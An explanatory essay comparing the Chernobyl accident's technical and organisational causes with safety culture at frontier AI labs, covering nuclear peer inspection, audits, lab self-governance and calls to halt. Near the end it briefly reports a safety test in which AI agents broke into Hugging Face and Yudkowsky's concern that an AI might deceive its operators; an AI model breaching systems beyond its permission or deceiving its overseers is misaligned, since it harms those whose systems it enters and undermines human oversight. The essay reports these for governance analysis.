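# Chernobyl's safety-culture failures as lessons for frontier AI labs

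## The accident and the two official accounts of its causes

A Soviet nuclear reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the disaster to argue that frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, should adopt the nuclear industry's safety practices or should halt. Both conclusions rest on a view of what caused the accident, and the official view changed between 1986 and 1992.

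The Chernobyl plant, about 100 km north of Kiev in Soviet Ukraine, had four RBMK reactors in service. The RBMK was a Soviet design that used boiling water as coolant and graphite as moderator. The explosion destroyed Unit 4, which had entered service in December 1983. Two people died within hours and 28 more died of acute radiation poisoning, according to an extract from David Mosey's book *Reactor Accidents* published in Nuclear Engineering International.

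The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote both official accounts. Its first report, INSAG-1, appeared in September 1986 and relied on what Soviet scientists had told a meeting in Vienna that August. Its second, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, revised the first after two Soviet inquiries re-examined the evidence. One of these, a commission led by N. A. Shteynberg for the Soviet nuclear regulator, examined the reactor's design and the staff's conduct rule by rule. INSAG-7 includes the commission's full report.

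### How a shutdown could add power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Slow neutrons do this far better than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In most Western power reactors, water is both coolant and moderator, so if the water boils away, the reaction dies down. In an RBMK, graphite is the moderator, and it stays in place even if the water boils away. The water carries off heat, but it also absorbs some neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer. More steam therefore meant more neutrons, more power and still more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient measures how much the reaction strengthens or weakens as voids replace water. The coefficient was positive in an RBMK with partly used fuel.

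The size of the effect depended on what was in the core. A new RBMK had about 240 extra absorbers among its fuel and a negative void coefficient. As the fuel burned up, the plants removed these absorbers and the coefficient rose. Unit 4 had one left in April 1986. The Shteynberg commission traced the high values to the designers' wish to get more energy from each load of fuel. It also found that the designers had wrongly calculated that an RBMK would shut itself down if it lost all its water. Calculations made in 1980 and later showed instead that reactivity (the tendency of the reaction to grow) would rise by about five times β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay. Once the rise exceeds β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons and multiply in fractions of a second, too fast for any mechanical rod to stop it.

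Low power made the reactor even less stable. Near full power, when power rose, the hotter fuel damped the reaction more than the extra steam strengthened it. At low power, the steam had the larger effect, because a given rise in power produces many times more steam by volume. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, who supervised the test that night, explained this in a November 1991 article in Nuclear Engineering International. The plant's staff had measured the balance of these effects only near full power, and the Shteynberg commission found no calculations or measurements for levels below half power.

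Operators restrain the reaction with control rods, which contain a neutron absorber. Unit 4 had 211, and all but 24 entered the core from above. Most of them had a 4.5 m length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorber. It kept water out of the channel while the absorber was up, since water there would have wasted neutrons. The core was 7 m high, so when an operator raised a rod fully, its displacer sat in the middle with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below.

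An emergency shutdown, or scram, lowered these rods at 0.4 m a second, so full insertion took 18 seconds. Absorber replaced water at the top of the core and weakened the reaction there, while graphite displaced the lower 1.25 m of water at the bottom. Because that water had been absorbing neutrons, the reaction at the bottom grew stronger for about the first three seconds. This did little harm if many rods were already partway into the core, since they began to absorb neutrons at once. But if nearly all the rods were at the top, the reaction at the bottom strengthened before it weakened. The weakening at the top did not cancel this effect, because the core was so large that its upper and lower halves could behave almost as separate reactors. Engineers call this fault the positive scram.

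Whether a scram was safe depended on the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorbing material still in the core as a number of equivalent control rods. The rules required a margin of at least 15 rods. Research after the accident, cited by the Shteynberg commission, quantified the effect of a scram at different margins. At about 30 rods, a scram cut the reaction strongly. At 15, it removed less than β of reactivity in the first six seconds, and at 7 it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

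### The test

The staff wanted to find out whether a turbine, once cut off from its steam, would spin long enough to power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. The safety design relied on this, but Unit 4 had gone into service without a test of it, and trials at the plant in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had not settled the question. The engineers planned to repeat the trial just before a maintenance shutdown, with the reactor producing 700 to 1,000 MW of heat, compared with 3,200 MW at full power.

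The operators began to lower the power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached half power before 04:00. At 14:00 they blocked the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required. Around the same time, the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test and keep supplying electricity because, as Dyatlov recalled, another power station was late starting up. The controller did not let them continue until about 23:00, and a new shift took over at midnight. The emergency cooling system stayed blocked for the roughly 11 hours up to the accident, and the reactor ran at half power for about nine of those hours.

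The long wait also changed the core. Fission produces xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons strongly, and after a cut in power it builds up faster than the weakened reaction can burn it off. At 00:28, as the operators switched from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 MW to 30 MW. Because the xenon was absorbing neutrons, they had to pull out more rods to raise the power again. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 MW and could not raise it further, so they decided to run the test at that level. At 01:03 and 01:07 they started the last two of the eight main pumps, as planned. The extra flow reduced the steam in the core, so they withdrew still more rods to keep the power up. Water now entered the core only about 3°C below boiling point.

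Engineers later calculated a margin of about 8 rods from reactor readings that a computer stored at 01:22:30. At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine, and the turbine and four of the pumps began to slow down. For the next half minute the instruments showed nothing that required action. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency button. The Shteynberg commission could not establish why. Three seconds later, with the power already above 530 MW, alarms signalled that it was too high and rising too fast. By 01:23:49 at least one fuel channel had burst. The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

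Overheated fuel had broken up and rapidly turned the surrounding water into steam. The enclosure around the core could withstand the rupture of only two of the core's roughly 1,660 channels at once. More than two ruptured, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate, tearing the remaining channels apart.

The trigger for the surge is still uncertain. INSAG thought the slowing pumps had probably added some steam and that the scram was probably the decisive contribution. The Shteynberg commission concluded that pressing the scram button initiated the accident, since the records show no rise in power before then. No complete calculation supports either account. Three Soviet computer models of the first seconds gave peaks of between 3.5 and about 80 times the starting power, and none of them reproduced the alarms at three seconds. INSAG declined to choose between the explanations because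 it considered a fault that could have caused the accident damning whether or not it did.

### What INSAG changed

In Vienna, the Soviet delegation attributed the accident to an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff and did not disclose the fault in the control rods. INSAG found this explanation plausible and did not look for another. The table compares the main charges of 1986, as INSAG-7 reports them, with the later findings.

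| Charge against the operators | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 MW | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| They blocked the emergency cooling | A violation | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They switched off the trip that stops the reactor when both turbines stop | The trip would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
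| They disabled the trip for low water in the steam drums | A violation | They left it at a lower setting, a technical breach, and it still worked |
| They let the power fall to 30 MW | Operator error | No operator error as such; cause unknown |
| They let the rod margin fall below 15 | A violation | A violation, with far graver effects than INSAG had understood in 1986 |

The second row is not fully settled. The Shteynberg commission agreed that the blocked emergency cooling system made no difference, but still counted blocking it as a breach of the operating procedures. INSAG took the many hours without emergency cooling as a sign that people at the plant took its protection lightly.

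The operators did break the written limit on the rod margin, but they could not readily see that they were doing so. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 m from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result, and no alarm sounded when the margin fell too low. The operators also misunderstood the limit's purpose, believing that it kept enough rods in the core to spread the power evenly. Nobody had taught them that a low margin raised the void coefficient and could make the emergency system increase the reactor's power.

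There was already reason to doubt the first account when the delegation gave it. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, the body responsible for the reactor's scientific basis, wrote to his director that the rods and the void coefficient were to blame, not the operators. Experts at the Ministry of Power reached a similar view by the end of the month. In June a Soviet scientific council set such findings aside and blamed the accident on staff error alone. Analysts outside the Soviet Union found that the published void effects alone could hardly reproduce the surge, and proposed the positive scram as a second mechanism. Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987.

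INSAG still faulted the operators in INSAG-7. It wrote that it was not retracting its first report, and it called critical actions of the staff "most ill judged". It criticized the change to the test most severely. When the power would not return to 700 MW, the staff altered the test conditions on the spot and carried on without stopping to think, although they knew the reactor was in a very different state from the one the plan assumed. INSAG also objected that nearly all the rods were at the top of the core, which would have put a quick shutdown in doubt even if the rods had had no design fault.

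### Who knew about the fault

The designers had several warnings. In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. A ministry commission set up the next year instead examined how the reactor behaved, and the Kurchatov Institute asked for a faster emergency shutdown system. The RBMK plants got one only after 1986. The staff at Chernobyl never learned what kind of accident had happened at Leningrad or what caused it. According to Dyatlov, that accident led to the limits on the rod margin, so the operators were given the limits without the main reason for them.

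Start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the positive scram at the end of 1983. According to the Shteynberg commission, tests of Chernobyl Unit 4 that winter showed it too. In December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a scram could add reactivity and that further study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief designer's institute told all plants with RBMK reactors that it intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. The restriction never entered the operating procedures, and nobody modified the rods. INSAG attributes this to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposed restriction might not have been enough, since the commission estimated that it would still have allowed a margin of 3 to 5 rods.

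The designers had sent out a notice about the fault, and the effect had appeared at Chernobyl itself, but the operators in the control room received neither an explanation of the danger nor a rule to guard against it. The claim that the designers kept the fault from the operators is therefore only partly right.

### The operators' defence

Dyatlov published his article a year before INSAG-7, so he was responding to the charges made in 1986. He admitted one mistake, that the staff had overlooked the fall in the rod margin, and he blamed that on the instruments. An operator at low power might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, and the device that gave the margin was useless while conditions were changing. In his view the staff had no reason to abandon the test, and abandoning it would not have helped, because pressing the shutdown button would have caused the same explosion.

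He was an interested party, but the Shteynberg commission supports much of his account. The commission judged that from about 00:30 the emergency system probably could not have stopped the reactor without damaging the core. It also found that the reactor could reach the same condition without a test or any improvisation. After an automatic cut from full power to 200 or 300 MW, which the procedures permitted, the margin could fall below 15 rods within about an hour, and a shutdown could then have ended in the same way.

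INSAG replied to arguments of this kind that the general rules were beside the point, because the test had its own written procedure and the staff departed from it when they could not reach the power it prescribed. Mosey directed the objection at INSAG-7 itself. He accepted that the operators improvised, but thought the emphasis on their errors was unfair and explained little. The Soviet nuclear industry put electricity production first, and he saw the operators' readiness to change procedures and switch off protection as a likely result. The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over how responsible a crew is for habits its industry taught it. The decision to run the test at 200 MW is the hardest to defend, since the crew did not need to know about the rod fault to see that the plan had failed.

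### Safety culture

INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" for habits of this kind in INSAG-1. The term spread without an agreed meaning, so INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4. Safety culture is the set of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensures that, as an overriding priority, safety issues at nuclear plants "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers structures as well as attitudes, and INSAG-4 sets out demands at three levels.

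At the level of policy, governments must give regulators enough staff, money and power to work without interference. Companies must declare that safety overrides production, and large ones must have internal safety units that report to senior management. Managers must define who is responsible for what and train people to understand what their mistakes could lead to. They must not base rewards on output alone, or punish errors in a way that leads people to hide them. Individuals must have a questioning attitude, take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate openly. The prudent approach includes "stopping and thinking if a problem arises", which INSAG later found missing on the night of the test. INSAG expected every organisation to say it already did all this, so it added visible signs to judge them by, including how long safety systems are out of service and whether special tests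 are independently examined beforehand.

INSAG-4's standard for safety culture covered designers and regulators as well as plant operators. INSAG-7 applied that standard to Chernobyl and found safety culture lacking throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, in design, engineering, construction, manufacture and regulation as well as operation. The Shteynberg commission's evidence supports this finding. The designers had limited the cases in which the emergency system shut the reactor down completely, because the grid depended heavily on these plants. They also left the design's breaches of the safety rules out of the documents sent for approval, and the authorities approved the design. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

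## The case for bringing nuclear safety culture into AI labs

People who want AI labs to learn from nuclear operators start from the claim that organisations cause accidents as much as machines do. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are normal in complex systems, because nobody can foresee every way the parts will interact. A standard example is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. A maintenance tag covered the lights showing the position of valves in the emergency feedwater lines, and the operators did not notice that a valve was closed.

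Advocates of this view think AI labs are more exposed to such accidents than nuclear plants. Reactor engineers work from settled physics, but AI developers have no comprehensive theory of the systems they train, so a small mistake can have strange results. While tidying some code, OpenAI researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. Overnight, the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text instead of helpful text.

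The proposed remedy is for AI labs to copy high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. The usual examples are air traffic control, aircraft carriers and many nuclear plants. Their staff treat a near miss as evidence of a weakness rather than proof that the safeguards worked. They report their own mistakes, rehearse emergencies, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank.

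### Chernobyl and the race between labs

Advocates of organisational reform use Chernobyl to argue that catastrophes can happen without competition. Many writers on AI risk blame competition, since a lab that fears its rivals may cut corners. The Chernobyl plant belonged to a state and had no competitors, yet an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a test and the reactor exploded. Advocates also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when the space race had largely faded, and the 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people.

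INSAG-7 supports only part of this. Chernobyl had no commercial rival, but it was under heavy pressure to produce, which had influenced both the design of the shutdown system and the timing of the test. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, traces the haste to the Soviet Politburo, which demanded faster construction of nuclear plants to meet energy needs. The industry ignored hazards and design flaws as it hurried to comply.

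Some details in their account are doubtful. They attribute the test's delay to end-of-quarter production quotas at nearby factories, but the quarter had ended on 31 March, and Dyatlov gave a different reason. They also write that investigators found no deviation from procedure by the operators, but INSAG-7 recorded that the operators breached the rod limit and departed from the test plan.

Chernobyl gives little reason to think that an organisation under no pressure would have had the same accident. But it shows that a monopoly can create its own pressure, so merging the AI labs into a single state project would not by itself make them careful. INSAG-7, the 1992 report, supports the wider claim about organisations better than the account that blames the night shift, because it found the same lack of safety culture among designers and regulators.

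### Why the habits are hard to acquire

Under one common plan for building very capable AI, a lab proceeds in steps, using its present systems to help make the next ones safe and pausing if the next step looks too dangerous. Before each step, someone has to ask whether the new system is safe to run, and stopping indefinitely has to be a real possibility. Everyone with power over the project must regard being ready to stop as one of their main duties. That includes the engineers, who could take what they know to another company.

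A promise to pause later is hard to keep. The warning signs may be subtle, and accepting them means abandoning plans people have spent years on. Once a project stops, its staff need other work, and some will fear for their jobs and press managers to resume. Researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the work elsewhere. Staff who never believed in the danger will look for ways around the rules, especially if they have worked under pointless security procedures before.

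Changing an organization's safety culture is slow. Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa, reported a fall in serious safety events after about eight years of reforms based on the high-reliability model. Hospital staff can see when they have harmed a patient, and they want to avoid it. Labs have less obvious feedback and may have less time, so some advocates argue that safety culture must be among a lab's top three priorities. If it ranks seventh, they expect managers to neglect it whenever it conflicts with something more urgent.

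Building a safety culture is harder in AI than in older hazardous industries. People take more care when they meet a danger often or would suffer from it themselves, but the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future and fall mostly on others. Airlines and nuclear plants reinforce safe habits with checklists and drills for known dangers, but these do not fit failures that nobody has seen yet. AI researchers also disagree about what the main risks are. Their norms come partly from start-ups, which value speed, and partly from academia, which values openness and where few people expect their work to cause harm.

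Advocates suggest that AI labs make up for missing safety routines with systematic hazard analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Audits work best where managers already care about safety, since a company that doesn't care can treat them as a formality. Even then, audits may make the company's indifference widely known.

Nuclear operators may also be the wrong model, because they run a design that others have finished, whereas a lab repeatedly builds something new. Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars are a closer match. They often split their engineers into a design team and a verification team. The verification team, which may be the larger, tries to find as many serious faults as possible. A self-driving car company can also release its product in stages, starting in a few districts and in good weather, and widen the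 limits as evidence accumulates.

### How American nuclear operators police one another

Changing one lab would leave the others free to carry on as before, so advocates also look to how American nuclear operators supervise each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, utilities that owned reactors saw that an accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes them as "hostages of each other", a phrase borrowed from a book title. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, and other nuclear operators pressed them to settle.

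US nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO monitors operating data from each plant and sends inspectors periodically. It gives the operator a report card and recommendations, and shares good practices among plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

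INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but operators who resist it face other consequences. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its policyholders, insures only INPO members and considers INPO's inspections when setting premiums. The NRC can revoke a plant's licence. Trout recounts that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

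Shared liability alone had not produced this system. A 1975 change in federal law made all operators liable for part of the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only after the accident. They did not form a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until Three Mile Island. A conventional insurer already covered them against claims by the public, but that had not prevented the accident either. Trout infers that mutual insurers handle such collective problems better than conventional ones. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it.

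Camacho reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding, though that record alone doesn't show how much is due to INPO and how much to government regulation. There is also evidence that membership saves money. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive estimated that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

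The new reactor companies, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, have not seen these benefits, and some regard INPO as red tape. In April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. At the same time, Nieh was pointing to the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans to reduce NRC inspections. Researchers whom Trout cites argue that self-policing lasts only while companies fear stricter regulation. If they are right, INPO's success could undermine self-policing by reducing that fear.

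### What the labs have in place

In October 2026, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* described the largest AI companies as hostages of one another and recommended the nuclear industry as a model. A reckless AI company endangers the reputation it shares with its rivals, which gives them a reason to restrain it. The comparison with the nuclear industry is imperfect, however, because the company may also get ahead of its rivals, and they may then feel compelled to follow, as Bhardwaj notes.

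Trout expects labs to be strongly tempted to cut corners on safety, because a careless lab gains from moving faster while its competitors suffer much of the harm from a public backlash. Even if all developers have good intentions, the more of them that independently decide whether a powerful system is safe to release, the greater the chance that at least one misjudges it.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw eight lessons from voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that such schemes can play an important role in AI. They also see a role for national regulators, to whom they address two of their seven recommendations.

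The labs' existing body, the Frontier Model Forum, does much less than INPO. In March 2025, six of its member companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says the exchange has already improved safety and security at member companies. But the agreement, as the Forum describes it, does not let members inspect or grade one another.

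A more ambitious body may follow. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided who would have to join, and did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta.

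The plan has less government support than INPO had. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough backing inside the Trump administration. In late September the companies had still not said how the body would enforce its standards. On 29 September President Trump announced a separate voluntary accord, in which AI companies promised internal controls, independent audits and supervision by their boards. He called it "morally binding", but *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) objects that it has no effective means of enforcement.

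Independent inspection is also weak. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. Most assessors use only public information. When a lab gives them private access, it can substantially influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its safety culture, by interviewing staff and reading internal records.

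Trout would supply the missing insurer by having governments require the main developers to insure themselves against catastrophic risks, in a way that encouraged them to form a mutual. Trout doubts that this would happen otherwise, because overconfident founders tend to buy too little insurance. Insurers would struggle to set prices without a history of accidents, as Trout concedes, but they would have a financial reason to study risks that the labs may neglect. Without such an insurer, or a US regulator that could revoke a lab's licence, American labs have little beyond their shared reputation to make a defiant member comply.

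### Whether managers can install a culture

Kroll and colleagues accept that AI developers should learn from Chernobyl, but warn against treating safety culture as something managers can install like an operating system, a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. A culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. It affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but does not by itself put them into effect. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the airline has already accepted that safety will sometimes cost it money.

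Common safety measures can fail when they become formalities. Companies may appoint an official critic, but experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when colleagues know the dissent is assigned. Documentation can also become a ritual. Before the Challenger launch, engineers repeatedly warned about the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. Labs that borrow the nuclear industry's vocabulary and paperwork could appear safe while making the same decisions as before.

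The best reply is that managers can change the rules under which a culture develops, even if they cannot create the culture directly. One good example, from Kroll and colleagues, is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is an error budget, a limit on failures that managers set in advance. When a service exceeds the limit, engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

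An AI lab could likewise decide in advance which test results would stop a release, and make whoever grants an exception face consequences for it. Error budgets serve internet companies' long-term interests because these companies lose money when their services fail. Where safety would cost a company money even in the long run, Kroll and colleagues think the constraint has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

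They would not endorse every use of their argument. They are concerned with harm from AI systems within particular organisations and societies, and they reject the focus on hypothetical future systems that motivates many advocates of nuclear-style safety. But the objection to treating culture as a tool applies whichever risks a lab is considering.

### Whether reform has to wait for a disaster

Most of the safety cultures that labs might copy developed after accidents. Aviation has a saying that "checklists are written in blood", and Kroll and colleagues agree that organisations often enforce precautions only after a disaster. American nuclear operators founded INPO after Three Mile Island, and the term "safety culture" arose from the response to Chernobyl.

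An accident far smaller than Chernobyl can still hurt a whole industry. Three Mile Island provoked a reaction from the public and regulators that reduced the nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. Kroll and colleagues note that nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance all changed once companies recognised that their survival depended on safety. Frequent small losses can also persuade an industry to change. Some hospitals adopted high-reliability methods because they were regularly killing patients by accident, and internet companies learned the consequences of failure from outages. AI labs would get no such regular reminders from the rare catastrophes that most worry AI safety researchers.

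An accident does not guarantee reform, as the Soviet response to the Leningrad accident of 1975 showed. American operators reformed after Three Mile Island in 1979, but Soviet reactors still had their faulty control rods at the time of Chernobyl seven years later.

Trout sees no reason why AI companies cannot act before a disaster, and argues that governments should help them, because public anger after one might lead to much harsher restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the institutions now forming will be hard to revise if a major incident forces hasty decisions. Smaller incidents have already had some influence. 李 connects the urgency behind the planned standards body with a safety test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, however. American operators knew from 1975 that they would have to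 pay for one another's accidents, but they began to police one another only after a reactor had melted.

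## The case for halting: a LessWrong thought experiment and Yudkowsky's comparison

Other writers draw a harsher conclusion from Chernobyl, that someone should stop people who are running a dangerous project they do not understand. Carlos Ramirez turned this into a thought experiment in his 2021 post *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-running interest in AI risk.

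### The guard outside the control room

Ramirez asks the reader to imagine being a guard at the plant on the night of the test. The guard hears an argument in the control room and goes in. Technicians say something is wrong with the reactor, but Dyatlov, the test supervisor, insists on continuing. The guard knows no physics and must decide whom to believe. Ramirez thinks the guard should have thrown Dyatlov out. Nobody would have given the guard a medal, because powerful people wanted the test finished and would have seen no proof of a disaster averted. The Soviet system that produced the danger would also have survived. Even so, Ramirez thinks it would have been wrong to see the danger and obey.

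He adds two other disasters. On the night before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued for a delay because of the cold. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but after NASA officials challenged them, they met again without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation. Ramirez thinks the engineers should have forced their way into that meeting or warned the astronauts.

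The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used Challenger to illustrate hindsight bias. He argued that the faulty seals look like an obvious warning only to people who know what happened. To prevent the disaster, NASA would have had to heed every warning that seemed as serious. Ramirez replies that no other warning was as serious, since NASA had never before launched after a major contractor explicitly advised against it.

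The port authorities in Beirut seized thousands of tons of ammonium nitrate from an abandoned ship and kept it in a warehouse for six years, until it exploded in 2020. No single night was decisive. Officials wrote to one another about the danger, but each decided that it was somebody else's problem, even though quite a few of them could have acted alone.

Ramirez thinks AI resembles Beirut more than the control room. He writes that "we're instead designing the RBMK reactor". At this stage there is no test to interrupt, and the danger comes from people who approve a flawed design because objecting would hurt their careers. He wants safety scientists to work on AI. He also wants a conference of researchers and the public with the power to enforce its decisions.

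### What the guard would have seen

A commenter pointed out that the quarrel came from a television drama. The commenter said that nobody in the real control room saw any sign of trouble with the reactor, and that the accident would probably have happened within weeks or months even if Dyatlov had died that morning. Ramirez accepted the correction and called Beirut the better analogy. He also quoted INSAG-7's criticism that the staff had changed the test without stopping to think, and concluded that the drama's only error was to make Dyatlov the one negligent person in the room.

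The correction is mostly right, since the reactor could have reached the same state without any test. The guard's position was also worse than the exchange suggests, because the emergency system was probably no longer safe to use and ordering an immediate shutdown might have caused the explosion. But the staff had more warning than the commenter claimed. They knew that the power had collapsed and that they could not restore it to the level in the test plan.

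Even AI lab employees without deep expertise can object when a team changes agreed conditions under pressure and without review. Refusing to take part is more forceful, but it helps only if stopping is safe and nobody else takes over.

A correct written objection can still fail, as the Kurchatov Institute's warning about the rods did. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the New York City Council about a similar experience, as Gioino reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026). Turner wanted to stop a Pentagon contract that he said did not rule out autonomous killing or mass surveillance. He sent Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and by Turner's account Google signed the contract before they had finished evaluating them. Turner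 left in June 2026. His complaint was about how a customer might use AI, not how the lab trained it, but he too could object but had no power to delay the decision.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was the most widely noticed. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

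Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not accuse them of faking it (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

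Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the employee who resigned had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of past misconduct at Anthropic, but better evidence of how the race looked to a participant.

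The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, disputed the popular story that Coxon was a programmer frightened by his own work. He argued that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the labs, and that his exit was part of a media strategy by effective altruists, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought Coxon had not foreseen the reaction, and attributed it to that year's events, including the Hugging Face break-in, which had made the public readier to listen. If Goertzel is right, outsiders can learn less from Coxon's alarm about what he saw inside the labs, but this does not affect what his colleagues said.

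Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building.

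Politicians reacted within days. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune backed a narrower bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). But the measure that followed at the end of September, the voluntary accord with President Trump, largely lets companies police themselves.

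On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. The council was considering bills to require outside approval of AI systems used in the city and to give whistleblowers a share of any fines. Coxon had started a public argument, which he could hardly have done by objecting inside a lab. But by leaving, he gave up any chance to refuse a particular step, and the labs kept training models.

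### Yudkowsky's comparison

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had made a more technical case in a thread on X in January 2025. He argued that AI labs fall below even Chernobyl's safety standard. The plant had written operating limits, operators who watched the reactor continuously, and a theory of how it could fail. He thought labs had none of these when they trained their models, and that an AI system, unlike a reactor, might deceive the people running it.

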